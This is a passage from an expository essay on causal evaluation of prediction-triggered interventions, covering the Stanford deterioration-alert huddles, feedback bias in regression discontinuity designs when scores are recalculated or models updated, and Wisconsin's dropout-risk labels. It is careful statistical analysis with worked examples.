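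The balance checks are fairly reassuring. The estimated jump at the cutoff was 1.5 years in age (interval −2.4 to 5.3) and 0.01 points in an index of existing illnesses (−2.8 to 2.8). A further check, on the time from admission to the highest score, is less suitable because an alert could affect that time. Gallo and colleagues report no such tests for some characteristics that differ across the band. For example, 17% of patients below the cutoff and 11% above it were Hispanic, and 10% below and 6% above had come in with a digestive problem. A gradual trend across 14 points of score could explain both differences, but an estimate of the jump at 65 would show whether it does.

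### An alert is not a completed huddle

The −10.4 points are the combined effect of the alert, the huddle and whatever care followed. Gallo and colleagues say they evaluated this whole package, not the score alone. The prediction may not have been the important part. According to Stanford Medicine, doctors often said they learned nothing new from the model, yet many hadn't taken the steps an at-risk patient needed. Ron Li, the study's senior author, describes the intervention in *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration* (Armitage, 2024) as "basically a conversation that otherwise may not have happened".

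Stanford Medicine puts documented adherence to the procedure at about 70% in the pilot's first 18 months, so some huddles either didn't happen or weren't recorded. Dividing −10.4 by 0.70 gives a fuzzy estimate that a completed huddle prevents about 15 escalations per 100 patients. This estimate is valid only if the alert affects patients solely through the huddle.

Stanford's survey suggests that the alert also affects patients in ways other than through the huddle. Of the 30 nurses who replied, about 90% said the tool changed how they cared for patients. Bedside nurses visited flagged patients more often or examined them more thoroughly, and charge nurses changed nurse assignments. These changes can help patients even when no huddle takes place. Suppose the alert prevents 10 escalations per 100 patients, and the extra nursing attention accounts for 4 of them. The huddles then prevent 6 escalations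 among the 70 patients who have one, an effect of 8.6 points. Dividing all 10 by 0.70 would overstate that effect as 14.3 points.

The 70% completion rate also depends on accurate records. Nurses documented huddles consistently, but doctors rarely documented anything. Half of the residents surveyed said they took no personal action on an alert, although many also said that the nurse contacted them about the patient. If staff held another 20 huddles per 100 alerts without recording them, the true completion rate would be 90%, and the effect of a huddle in the example would be about 11 points, even if the alert worked only through huddles. If staff instead filled in some forms without a real discussion, the true rate would be below 70% and the effect of a real huddle would be larger.

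Scaling up would be reasonable in a hospital where the alert went only to a coordinator whose sole response was to call a huddle. The hospital would also need to reliably record huddles on both sides of the cutoff, including similar discussions about unflagged patients. The completion rate should come from patients with scores near 65, because staff may respond differently to patients who are obviously very ill. Even then, the result would apply only to patients who get a huddle because of the alert. Stanford could measure the huddle's contribution more directly by sending every alert as usual but requiring a huddle for a random half.

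Comparing patients who got a review with those who didn't is much less reliable. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) did this for a different alert, which staff were free to ignore. Of 2,906 patients with an alert, staff reassessed or treated 1,409 within 24 hours. About 1.1% of these (roughly 15 patients) had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.1% of the others (roughly 31). But staff chose whom to reassess, and they may have passed over patients they thought they couldn't help. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert could also be counted as unreviewed because nobody had time to respond. The study adjusted for other differences between the patients, but this can't be relied on to remove either bias.

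### An outcome made of staff decisions

Unlike cardiac arrest, calling a rapid response team or moving a patient to intensive care is a decision by staff. A huddle can change these decisions without changing how ill the patient is. For example, a nurse who is worried about a patient's breathing might normally call the team. If the alert has already brought a doctor to the bedside, the nurse may not need to call, and then no escalation is recorded.

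Suppose 30 of every 100 patients at the cutoff have an escalation without the alert and 20 have one with it. If 6 of the 10 avoided escalations are calls that the huddle replaced, the alert prevented only 4 deteriorations. Avoiding those 6 calls saves the team time but doesn't reduce harm.

Real benefits can also go unmeasured with this outcome. A huddle might lead to a planned transfer to intensive care at noon instead of an emergency transfer at midnight. Gallo and colleagues identified transfers from a change in the patient's location, so each would count as one escalation, although the earlier move may have prevented serious damage. An alert could also increase escalations while reducing harm, if it made staff quicker to call for help.

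Fewer transfers to intensive care would be more convincing evidence of benefit than fewer calls, because a conversation can't easily replace intensive care. The estimated effect on transfers is larger (−7.5 points, against −4.1 for calls and arrests), but neither estimate is distinguishable from zero.

Death doesn't have this problem of definition, but the estimated effect on deaths is far too imprecise to be useful. The interval ranges from the alert preventing about 6 deaths per 100 patients to causing about 6. Reducing that margin to 1 death per 100 would take about 36 times as many patients near the cutoff. Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic index, so a study pooling many of them might include enough patients.

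The estimate for escalation or death is −7.0 points, compared with −10.4 for escalation alone, although the combined outcome adds only patients who died without an escalation. If both estimates had used the same bandwidth and weights, the difference would mean that such deaths rose by 3.4 points at the cutoff. Total deaths hardly changed, so fewer patients would have died after an escalation and more without one. Huddles could cause this by helping dying patients avoid intensive care that they didn't want, or by taking the place of a call that a patient needed. The different bandwidths or chance could also explain it. Reviewing the records of patients who died without an escalation, on both sides of the cutoff, would be a good way to find out.

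### Evidence from other hospitals

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared how well six scores predicted deterioration in 362,926 hospital stays. The Epic index did worse than NEWS, which staff can calculate by hand. At the high-risk cutoff, the median warning came 1 hour before deterioration for the Epic index and 8 hours before for NEWS. A huddle due within two hours can't do much about a deterioration one hour away, which is another reason to doubt that the true effect is as large as 10 points. However, the study's cutoff may not match Stanford's, and a poor prediction can still lead to a useful conversation.

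Evidence on patient outcomes is mixed. Hait cites a large 2020 study that linked automated alerts, backed by rapid response teams, to lower mortality. Gallo and colleagues cite a review that found only one trial that randomised individual patients, in which alerts made no significant difference to transfers to intensive care. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) cites a Cochrane review that found no consistent benefit to patients from early warning scores combined with rapid response systems. Inside Precision Medicine quotes Amol Verma of the University of Toronto, who wrote in a 2024 commentary that few studies had rigorously tested the scores' effect on patients and only a small number had found better outcomes.

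A larger randomised trial is under way in South Korea. According to its protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, four hospitals switched to an AI warning system in stages between April 2025 and March 2026, and the researchers expect to submit the first results in 2027. The trial doesn't require staff to follow a set procedure after an alert, so it will measure the effect of introducing alerts rather than of completing a review. Because it covers general-ward patients at every score, its results can also reflect any harm to unflagged patients whose nurses were busy with flagged ones. Such harm would inflate the apparent benefit at Stanford's cutoff.

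## Scores that are recalculated after an alert and models that are updated

Gallo and colleagues used each Stanford patient's highest score, so an alert that changed later scores would affect which patients were near the cutoff. Hait works out how large the resulting error can be.

### Two assessments of one patient

Suppose the cutoff is 65, and two equally ill patients are each assessed twice. The first patient scores 65.2, which triggers an alert and early treatment, and then scores 60. The second patient scores 64.8, gets no alert, gets worse and then scores 75, which triggers an alert. Without early treatment, the first patient would have reached 75 too.

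The two patients' highest scores are 65.2 and 75, so a study of patients within a few points of the cutoff includes the first and leaves out the second, although they were almost identical at the start. The group just above the cutoff therefore contains some patients who were on course to reach 75, but the group just below contains none, because anyone who goes on to score 75 has a highest score far above 65.

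A patient's highest score still classifies treatment correctly, because it is 65 or more exactly when the patient had at least one alert. But the treated and untreated patients near the cutoff may be different kinds of patient.

Hait measures scores from the cutoff, so the cutoff is 0, and defines four quantities:

- X is the first score.
- Z is the second score the patient would have without an alert at the first assessment.
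- K is the number of points by which an early alert lowers the second score. It is negative if the alert raises the score.
- M is the higher of the two scores that the software actually records.

The first patient above has X = 0.2, Z = 10 and K = 15. The recorded second score is Z − K = −5, so M = 0.2.

Some patients with M near 0 had their highest score at the second assessment. They had no early alert, so K doesn't affect them, and they are alike on both sides of the cutoff. The others had their highest score at the first assessment. Those just below the cutoff had no alert, so their Z must be below 0. For those just above it, the alert changed the second score from Z to Z − K. Z − K must be below 0, so Z can be anything below K.

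Hait assumes that treatment changes the outcome by the same average amount τ whether it comes early or late. Everyone just above the cutoff gets it and nobody just below does, so

jump = τ + (untreated average just above − untreated average just below).

The "untreated average" is the average outcome those patients would have had without any alert. The bracketed part is the *composition term*. The continuity assumption makes it zero in an ordinary regression discontinuity, but here the alert itself can break that assumption, even if nobody has tampered with a score.

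### When alerts move scores in one direction

In Hait's main example, X and Z are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. A patient's risk of a bad outcome without treatment is 40% + 20% × Z, so it ranges from 20% to 60%. Treatment lowers the risk by 4 percentage points.

Suppose every early alert lowers the second score by 0.5. For every 100 patients just below the cutoff, there are then 125 just above it. Of these, 100 resemble the patients below and have an average untreated risk of 35%. The other 25 would have crossed the cutoff by up to 0.5 at the second assessment, and their untreated risk averages 45%. The average untreated risk just above the cutoff is

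(100 × 35% + 25 × 45%) ÷ 125 = 37%.

Treatment lowers this to 33%. The jump is 33 − 35 = −2 points, half the true effect.

Hait proves a general version of this calculation. Write f₋ and f₊ for the density of M (how thickly patients are spread along the score) just below and just above the cutoff, and J for f₊ − f₋. If alerts never raise scores, then

bias = (J ÷ f₊) × (untreated risk of the added patients − untreated risk just below the cutoff).

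In the example, this is (25 ÷ 125) × (45% − 35%) = 2 percentage points. The same formula holds if alerts never lower scores, except that J is negative and the relevant patients are those the alert removes from the group just above the cutoff.

The density test can therefore do more than detect manipulation. If feedback runs in only one direction and the density is exactly continuous, there is no bias. If the density jumps, the size of the jump limits the bias, which for a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed the relative jump J ÷ f₊, or 20 percentage points in the example. That limit is too loose to be very useful, but an analyst who can defend a limit of 10 points on the difference in untreated risk can reduce the limit on the bias to 2 points.

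A density test can miss a real jump at the cutoff, so a nonsignificant result does not establish that the density is continuous there. With 500 patients on each side within the bandwidth, the test's usual standard error implies that it would miss a 25% jump more often than not. Hait therefore recommends assuming the worst end of the confidence interval for the relative jump.

Gallo and colleagues expected that if alerts lowered later scores, the bias would make their estimate too close to zero. For a helpful alert, the bias would normally run in that direction, but it can be large enough to reverse the estimate's sign. In Hait's example, if alerts lower the second score by 1, a true reduction of 4 points appears as an increase of 1 point. If alerts instead raise the second score by 0.25, the reduction appears slightly larger than it is, at 4.4 points.

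### A smooth density can hide the problem

The density test can fail completely if alerts lower some scores and raise others. Successful treatment may lower one patient's score, while closer monitoring may detect worse vital signs in another patient and raise that patient's score. In Hait's example, K is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The table shows who is near the cutoff, per 100 patients on each side.

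| Patients near the cutoff | Just below | Just above | Untreated risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First score at the cutoff, Z below it | 50 | 25 | 30% |
| First score at the cutoff, Z above it | 0 | 25 | 50% |
| Second score at the cutoff, X below it | 50 | 50 | 40% |
| All patients | 100 | 100 | 35% below, 40% above |

Raising the second score by 1 moves 25 lower-risk patients out of the group just above the cutoff to well past it. Lowering it by 1 brings in 25 higher-risk patients whose second scores would otherwise have been far above the cutoff. The group still has 100 patients, but their average untreated risk rises by 5 points to 40%. Treatment lowers it to 36%, compared with 35% just below the cutoff. The true reduction of 4 points therefore appears as an increase of 1 point, even though the density is continuous.

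A shift of 1 is extreme because it is half the range of the score. With upward and downward shifts of size k, the bias in this example is 5 points × k², so a shift of 0.5 causes a bias of 1.25 points and a shift of 0.2 causes a bias of only 0.2 points. Hait also tries bell-shaped scores with a correlation of 0.5 between the two assessments. The true effect there is −0.04, and the bias is 0.034 for shifts of one standard deviation and 0.011 for shifts of half a standard deviation. Moderate feedback is therefore more likely to distort the size of an effect than to reverse its sign, at least when the effect is as large as this one.

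Feedback in both directions is plausible for machine-learning scores that draw on hospital records. Hait cites a 2018 study in which Agniel and colleagues found that whether and when a laboratory test is ordered predicts survival separately from the test result. Staff usually order more tests after an alert, so a model that has learned from such patterns may raise the patient's score because of those orders. But Hait hasn't shown that balanced feedback occurs in any hospital or reanalysed any clinical study. The paper gives a reason to check the Stanford estimate, but it provides no evidence that the estimate is wrong.

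### Narrower bandwidths and larger samples

The estimate would be wrong here even if straight lines fit the data perfectly, because the patients immediately on either side of the cutoff differ. A narrower bandwidth helps when the lines fit badly, so it would not correct this error.

Hait simulated the balanced example with a treatment that does nothing, using 20,000 patients per simulation. The true jump in the highest-score analysis is then 5 points. With a bandwidth of 0.2, the analysis wrongly found a significant effect in 30.7% of simulations, instead of the expected 5%. Halving the bandwidth reduced this to 18.0%, but only because the estimates became noisier, while their average stayed near 5 points.

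More data makes the error more misleading because the confidence intervals narrow around the wrong value. With the 4-point reduction restored, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect in 81.5% of simulations with 20,000 patients and in 32.5% with 200,000. Using machine learning to adjust for other patient characteristics has a similar drawback. In a smaller test, it cut the standard error to about a quarter of its original size, and the intervals contained the true effect only 30% of the time, compared with 89% without feedback.

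### Using the first score instead

No alert can have affected a patient's first score, X, so a study can avoid feedback by using X as the running variable. The design is then fuzzy, because some patients just below the cutoff at the first assessment get an alert at the second. In Hait's example, half of them do. Crossing the cutoff at the first assessment therefore raises the share who ever get an alert from 50% to 100% and lowers the rate of the bad outcome by 2 percentage points. Dividing the change in the outcome by the change in the share alerted gives −2 ÷ 0.50 = −4 percentage points, which is the true effect regardless of how the alert changes later scores.

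Dividing the jump in risk by the jump in the share of patients who ever get an alert is valid only if early and late alerts work equally well. Suppose an early alert lowers risk by 4 points and a late one by 1. Just above the cutoff, every patient gets an early alert, so average risk falls by 4 points. Just below it, half the patients get a late alert, so average risk falls by 0.5 points. The jump is −3.5 points, and dividing by 0.50 gives −7, which is larger than either effect. This happens because crossing the cutoff gives half the patients an earlier alert, and dividing counts that benefit as part of the effect on the other half, who would otherwise get no alert. The undivided −3.5 is still a valid estimate of the effect of crossing the cutoff at the first assessment when later alerts continue as usual.

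Economists have studied repeated treatments in other settings. A party that narrowly wins a seat may lose it at the next election, and a school district whose voters reject a spending plan may hold another vote a year later. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (Ruggieri, 2023) aims to estimate the effect of the first treatment as if no later one followed. It assumes that later treatment doesn't affect earlier outcomes, and that groups at the cutoff that go on to receive different later treatments would otherwise have followed parallel trends. The second assumption suits Ruggieri's application, house prices after school spending votes, because prices exist for every year. It is hard to apply to deaths in hospital, which have no trend for an individual patient. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity under Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Hsu and Shen, 2024) instead uses later scores, and possibly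 other recorded characteristics, to account for differences between people who get later treatment and people who don't.

The first score also has practical drawbacks. In Hait's simulations, fuzzy estimates based on the first score varied about twice as much as those based on the highest score. Hospitals usually calculate the first score soon after admission, when few patients may be near the cutoff. Many of those just below it may cross within hours, which would leave only a small jump in treatment by which to divide the jump in outcomes.

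Hait suggests reporting both analyses. A clear disagreement between them would suggest feedback, although a timing effect or a difference in the patients each analysis covers could also cause it. Agreement wouldn't rule out feedback, because some patterns of feedback produce little or no bias.

### Bounds when only the highest score is available

Some datasets contain only the outcome and the highest score. If feedback may run in both directions, the density jump shows only the *net* movement of patients, which was zero in the balanced example although 25 patients had left and 25 had arrived. Hait's bounds require the analyst to supply a limit on the total movement (here 50 per 100 patients just above the cutoff, or γ = 0.5) and a range, from L to U, for the untreated risk of the patients who moved.

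When the density is continuous, the true effect lies within

jump ± γ × (U − L) ÷ 2.

With a jump of +1 point, γ = 0.5 and risks between 20% and 60%, the range is 1 ± 10, or −9 to +11 points. It includes the true value of −4, but also positive values, so we can't tell whether the alert helps. Even with γ = 0.05, meaning that at most 5 patients per 100 enter or leave the group, the range is 0 to 2 points. Because this includes 0, we can't conclude that the alert does harm.

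These bounds assume unlimited data. Hait also gives a confidence procedure for yes-or-no outcomes, which requires further limits on how quickly the density and the risk can change near the cutoff. With 200,000 simulated patients, its intervals for the balanced example were 33 points wide on average. They always contained the true effect, so they are wider than necessary. But much of the width comes from not knowing γ, which can't be determined from the highest scores, however many there are. A hospital that has stored the full sequence of scores would do better to use the first score.

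### When earlier patients change the model or the cutoff

An alert can also affect other patients' scores if the hospital updates its model with patients' outcomes. For example, a clinic might refer patients to a heart-disease prevention programme when their predicted risk is high. An early patient is referred and avoids a heart attack. The clinic then updates the model with that outcome, which slightly lowers the predicted risk of similar people, and a later patient falls just below the cutoff. If the early patient had not been referred and had suffered a heart attack, the later patient might have been referred.

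Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, develop a method for this situation. They allow one patient's treatment to influence whether a later patient gets treatment, but assume it doesn't change how the later patient's treatment works. This assumption would fail if a surge of referrals filled the programme and lengthened the wait for everyone.

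The aim is to estimate the effect at the current cutoff for scores from the current model. Using only patients who arrived since the last update may leave too few. Pooling all patients by their distance from the cutoff in force when they arrived would mix people whose risk was near 10% with people whose risk was near 18%. It also ignores that the same score can mean different things in different versions of the model.

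The solution is to give each patient a list of *counterfactual risks*, the scores the patient would have received from every version of the system so far. Suppose the clinic first refers people at 10% and later introduces a new model with a cutoff of 18%. Two people each score 15% on the old model and 16% on the new one, but one arrived before the change and the other after it. The clinic referred only the first, so their outcomes can be compared directly, which a fixed cutoff never allows.

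Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues prove that, for people with a given list of scores, the average outcome under treatment equals the limit of the observed average among treated people as their lists approach the given list. The same is true without treatment, using untreated people. If the system never changes, every score on the list is the same and the theorem reduces to the ordinary result.

The proof assumes that people with similar lists of scores have similar average outcomes under each treatment, which extends the continuity assumption from one score to the whole list. It also requires that every score on the list can be calculated. It is easy to run an old model on a new patient, but less straightforward to run a new model on an old patient, because that patient's outcome may have helped train the model. The method runs the new model anyway and treats one person's influence on it as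 negligible.

The comparison between the two people above also assumes, less visibly, that early and late patients come from the same population and that treatment works equally well throughout. This is a serious limitation, since hospitals often update models because patients or medical practice have changed. If outcomes improve over time for some other reason, the improvement would look like an effect of not being referred.

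### The estimator and its tests

The estimate takes three steps. The first step fits a regression of the outcome on the list of scores, with separate smooth curves for treated and untreated patients. A system with 26 updates gives each patient 27 scores, but most are nearly identical, so the method keeps the current score and compresses the extra information in the others into a few components. The second step uses the regression to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment. The third averages the difference between the two predictions, with most weight on patients whose score under the current model is close to the current cutoff.

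The weights apply only to the last step. The first step fits curves to data from patients at every score, so a poor fit far from the cutoff can affect the estimate at the cutoff. Local linear regression largely avoids this problem.

Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues simulated five programmes with 3,000 patients each, based on people in an American health survey. The cutoff was 10% for the first 400 patients and changed after every 100 from then on. These are the results of one run of each:

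| What the system updates | Outcome | Estimate (95% interval) | True effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cutoff, to refer 30% of patients | Attends a prevention visit | 24.0 points (19.3 to 28.8) | 24.7 |
| Cutoff, to treat 30% of patients | Change in cholesterol, mg/dL | −2.0 (−3.1 to −1.0) | −1.7 |
| Cutoff, to reach a target benefit | Change in cholesterol, mg/dL | −3.0 (−3.9 to −2.0) | −2.7 |
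| Model, to correct its predictions | Heart attack or similar event | 13.2 points (3.9 to 22.5) | 9.0 |
| Model, to remove race and gender | Heart attack or similar event | 12.8 points (3.4 to 22.1) | 9.0 |

(The simulated treatment in the last two rows increases heart attacks. That is odd for a preventive programme but doesn't matter for testing the method.)

The estimates are good when only the cutoff moves and less precise when the model changes too. Over 2,000 runs of each programme, the method had less bias and smaller errors than a plain difference in averages and three standard adjustments for patient characteristics. Those adjustments work poorly when a score almost completely determines treatment. None of the four alternatives was a regression discontinuity, so the tests don't show how much the new method improves on a separate cutoff analysis for each version of the system. The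 simulated patients also came from a population that never changed, as the method assumes, so the tests don't show how well it works when the population changes.

The third programme shows the danger of updating too readily. It moved its cutoff towards the score at which the estimated benefit was large enough. The true value of that score was 30.5%, but according to the team's code walkthrough, *Adaptive RD demonstration*, the cutoff was 20% after about 1,000 patients, rose to 34% after 1,900 and ended at 27%. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues recommend a warm-up period, infrequent updates and blending each new value with the old one. These precautions stop the system from reacting to noise and keep any one patient's influence on later scores small.

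### A moving cutoff in emergency departments

The method grew out of a programme to prevent falls among older people. *Effectiveness of an Emergency Department–Based Machine Learning Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Hekman, Cochran and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan for evaluating the programme in three emergency departments in the American Midwest. When a doctor prepares to discharge a patient aged 65 or over with a high predicted risk of falling, the software recommends a referral to a falls clinic. The team retrains the model for each department before introducing it there, and the cutoff can change during the study.

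Their plan handles a moving cutoff more simply, by grouping patients by arrival date and comparing flagged and unflagged patients within each group. If the cutoff and model stay fixed within a period, no patient's outcome can affect another's flag in that period. The comparison also doesn't require patients in different years to be alike. However, it estimates an average effect over past cutoffs instead of the effect at the current one, so a hospital could usefully report both analyses.

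Neither approach can make up for a weak response to the flag. By April 2023, the software had flagged 1,326 visits, doctors had written 394 referrals, and 45 patients had scheduled an appointment. The study's sample-size calculation assumes that the flag prevents 10 falls per 100 patients. With about 3 appointments per 100 flagged visits, the clinic could hardly prevent more than 3 falls per 100 flagged visits, so any larger benefit would need another source, such as the doctor's advice. These are early figures, and the team has since taken steps to get more patients to the clinic.

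### What the system has to record

Both kinds of study depend on records that many organisations overwrite. A file with one score per patient and today's cutoff isn't enough.

| Record | Why researchers need it |
| --- | --- |
| Every score and its time | To find the first score and the first crossing, and to see how scores move after an alert |
| The cutoff in force at that time | To tell who should have had an alert |
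| The model version, in a form that still runs | To calculate counterfactual risks |
| The inputs the model used | To reproduce the original score |
| The data behind each update | To check whether a few patients had a large influence on it |
| Each alert's delivery and the patient's eligibility | To tell who actually had an alert |
| The times of treatments and outcomes | To separate what happened before an alert from what happened after it |

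The first simulated programme referred 54% of its first 400 patients at a cutoff of 10%, then about 30% of patients once the cutoff settled near 18%. An analyst who lacked the second record and applied the final cutoff to everyone would classify roughly 100 of those first 400 patients as untreated, although the programme had referred them.

Alert logs can also be misleading. Stanford's database included silent test alerts that never reached the care team, so some patients with scores below 65 appeared to have triggered an alert. In the falls programme, the team changed the software partway through to exclude patients who already had a clinic appointment. Without the date of that change, a researcher couldn't tell why some high-scoring patients weren't flagged.

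Hospitals should save the inputs the model used, because medical records change afterwards. If a blood sample taken at 9:00 produces a result at 11:00 and the result is recorded under 9:00, rerunning the model for 10:00 would use a result that wasn't available then. The recalculated score could fall on the other side of the cutoff from the one that staff acted on.

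## Dropout risk labels in Wisconsin schools

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used the cutoffs between dropout risk labels to estimate whether a higher-risk label made students more likely to graduate. Schools had years to respond to a warning that a student might drop out, whereas hospital staff respond to an alert within hours and their records show at least part of what they do. For the Wisconsin students, researchers have risk scores and graduation records but almost no information about how schools responded to the warnings.

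### The labels and who saw them

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. Its machine-learning models estimated the chance that each student in grades 6 to 9 would finish high school within the usual four years. The models used the previous year's attendance, suspensions, school moves and test scores, along with demographics and information about the school.

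School staff could log on to a state website to see the results. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the site showed each student's score from 0 to 100, a label of low, moderate or high risk, and separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, mobility and tests. About 11% of students were labelled high risk and 6% moderate risk.

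The main users were high-school counsellors, who had to decide which new ninth-graders to help first. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction recommended that they start with high-risk students and then turn to moderate-risk ones. Its *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)* compares the warning to a car's "check engine" light and asks schools to give at-risk students more intensive services. But the department didn't require any particular service, and DEWS was not part of the system that holds schools accountable for results.

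### How the margin of error sets the label

Write p for the score and e for its margin of error, which the software also calculated. The label depended on both:

- high risk if p + e is below 78.5;
- low risk if p − e is above 78.5;
- moderate risk otherwise.

A low score means a high risk of dropping out, so the higher-risk label applies below each cutoff. The margin was about 3 points for most students. With that margin, a student scoring 75.4 has an upper value of 78.4 and is labelled high risk, while a student scoring 75.6 has an upper value of 78.6 and is labelled moderate risk. The boundary between moderate and low risk is a score of about 81.5.

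The running variable is therefore p + e at the moderate–high boundary and p − e at the low–moderate boundary, with a cutoff of 78.5 for both. Using the score alone would misclassify some students because the margin varies. For example, a student scoring 75 is high risk if the margin is 3 but moderate risk if it is 4. When a new exam widened the margins for the preliminary 2016–17 scores, more students were labeled moderate risk and fewer were labeled high or low risk.

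Staff saw the score as well as the label, but the score hardly changes across the boundary, so a jump in the graduation rate there would be due to the label. But the department let schools set their own thresholds. In schools that did so, crossing 78.5 may not have changed how staff treated a student, which would pull the average jump towards zero.

### What the estimates rule out

Perdomo and colleagues had data on about 215,000 students in four eighth-grade cohorts. For the main estimates, they used students within 1 point of a cutoff, in districts that logged on to the website at least once a year. Effects are percentage-point changes in the on-time graduation rate.

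| Change of label | Bandwidth | Students | Effect | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate to high | 0.5 points | 952 | +5.7 | −4.0 to 15.5 |
| Moderate to high | 1 point (main) | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Moderate to high | 2 points | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Low to moderate | 0.5 points | 1,390 | +3.0 | −4 to 10 |
| Low to moderate | 1 point (main) | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |
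| Low to moderate | 2 points | 5,264 | +1.9 | −1.7 to 5.5 |

(The paper gives 1 instead of 10 as the upper limit in the fourth row. That must be a misprint, since it is below the estimate itself, and the reported p-value implies about 10.)

The main interval for the effect of the high-risk label runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of about 12. Any effect in this range, including none, is compatible with the data, and effects outside it are unlikely. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so a study of this size would fail to detect a true gain of 5 points about 70% of the time.

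A 5-point gain in the graduation rate would be a very large effect for a change of label. Perdomo and colleagues compare it to the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. A 1-point gain is more plausible and could still be worthwhile, because the warnings cost schools almost nothing. But the study would need about 95 times as many students near the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small.

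The estimate for the high-risk label falls by half in the widest band, although Perdomo and colleagues, who chose the bandwidth by hand, say that the results hardly depend on it. The drop could be noise, but it makes "about 5 points" seem too high as a summary. A wider band is probably better here because graduation rates rise roughly in a straight line with the score, so including more students should add little bias. The band could extend about 6 points above the cutoff before it reached students labelled low risk.

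The reported 75% interval for the high-risk label runs from 0.8 to 8.8 points. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because a 75% interval would exclude zero a quarter of the time even if the label had no effect.

The usual checks found no sign of manipulation, and students on either side of the cutoffs had similar attendance and backgrounds. A less visible problem is that the department kept only the final scores, although schools had first received preliminary ones in the autumn. The department found that the update changed very few students' labels. But a small change in score is most likely to change the label of a student near a cutoff, so those few may be concentrated among the students the study uses.

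A second test looked for effects at any score. The department retrained its models every year, so students with the same characteristics could get slightly different scores in different years. If the scores influenced graduation, knowing a student's score should improve a prediction based on those characteristics. It didn't, but Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may have varied too little for the test to detect an effect.

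### Four explanations for a missing effect

Liu and colleagues, a group that includes Perdomo, later described the Wisconsin results as suggesting "weak or null effects", though the intervals also allow a substantial benefit. If the true effect at the moderate–high cutoff is zero, staff may not have looked at the labels, or may have looked and done nothing. They may also have offered help that didn't work, or helped students on both sides of the cutoff. As with deferral to a human, a zero effect could also simply mean the cutoff is well placed.

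The next table shows what school records might contain in each of the four cases, with invented figures per 100 students near the cutoff. In every case, the graduation rate is 82% on both sides of the cutoff.

| Explanation | Staff saw the label | Extra help, moderate side | Extra help, high side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff didn't look | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Staff looked and did nothing | 90 | 20 | 20 |
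| The extra help didn't work | 90 | 20 | 60 |
| Staff helped students on both sides | 90 | 60 | 60 |

Extra help jumps at the cutoff only when the label changes who gets it. In that case, a precise fuzzy estimate near zero would show that the help did little for the compliers. In the other three cases, help does not jump, so researchers cannot divide by the jump and have to compare the levels of viewing and help instead. Schools would therefore need to record help for moderate-risk students as carefully as for high-risk ones.

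The only such records in the study are log-ins. About two-thirds of districts logged on each year, and larger districts and those with lower graduation rates logged on more often. A log-in identifies the district but not the school, and one visit was enough to download every student's score, so the log-ins can't be used to tell whether a counsellor ever saw a particular student's label.

The log-in data also cover the wrong years. They run from 2018 to 2021, but the students in the study were in eighth grade between 2013–14 and 2016–17 and had all started high school by 2018. By limiting the analysis to regular users, Perdomo and colleagues selected districts that looked at later students' labels, and some of those districts may have ignored the system in its early years.

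Some evidence suggests that staff looked at the warnings without acting on them. Clune and Knowles (2016), in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools*, describe how DEWS, which Knowles built, was supposed to work: schools get the data, staff discuss it and help the students at risk, and those students do better. The paper cites an unpublished study of middle-school principals that found a weak link between the warnings and any help. The department could offer guidance and training but couldn't make schools act. Notes of staff meetings would show whether staff had considered a student and decided against extra help, or had never discussed the student.

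If students did get help, researchers would need to know what kind, when it began and how much each student received. Six months of weekly tutoring and one conversation with a counsellor might both appear in a file as "intervention". The label could also do harm that cancels out the benefit. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Maurice Newton, a Black student in Wisconsin, says that being called high risk doesn't motivate students to graduate. Newton learned of the system only from a reporter. For students who never saw their label, any harm would have to come through staff, for example if teachers expected less of them.

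Schools may well have helped students on both sides of the cutoff. A counsellor who works down a list sorted by score will treat students scoring 75.4 and 75.6 much the same, whatever their labels. Schools also had their own ways of spotting struggling students, and a student just above the cutoff one year may have had a high-risk label the year before. The help might then be excellent, and DEWS might even have prompted it, without producing a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff.

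The explanation probably differs from school to school. If the label raised graduation by 4 points in a quarter of schools and had no effect in the rest, the average effect would be 1 point, far too small for this study to detect.

Clune and Knowles proposed a dashboard where schools would enter the help given to each student, along with current grades and attendance. This would have supplied most of the missing records. Even without it, the state could use data it already collects to check whether the next year's attendance jumps at the cutoff. Attendance responds sooner than graduation, so a clear improvement on the high-risk side would suggest that staff had acted on the label.

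Other studies use random assignment instead of a cutoff. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Getting Students on Track for Graduation* reports a trial of a different early warning system, which researchers randomly assigned to about half of 73 schools. After a year, fewer students in those schools were chronically absent or had failed a course, though the effect on graduation is unknown. Comparing whole schools includes the effects of help given to any student, even one on the safer side of a cutoff. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial cited by Liu and colleagues found that advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. That trial tested a specific form of help, whereas schools using DEWS decided for themselves what to do.

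### Accurate predictions without better outcomes

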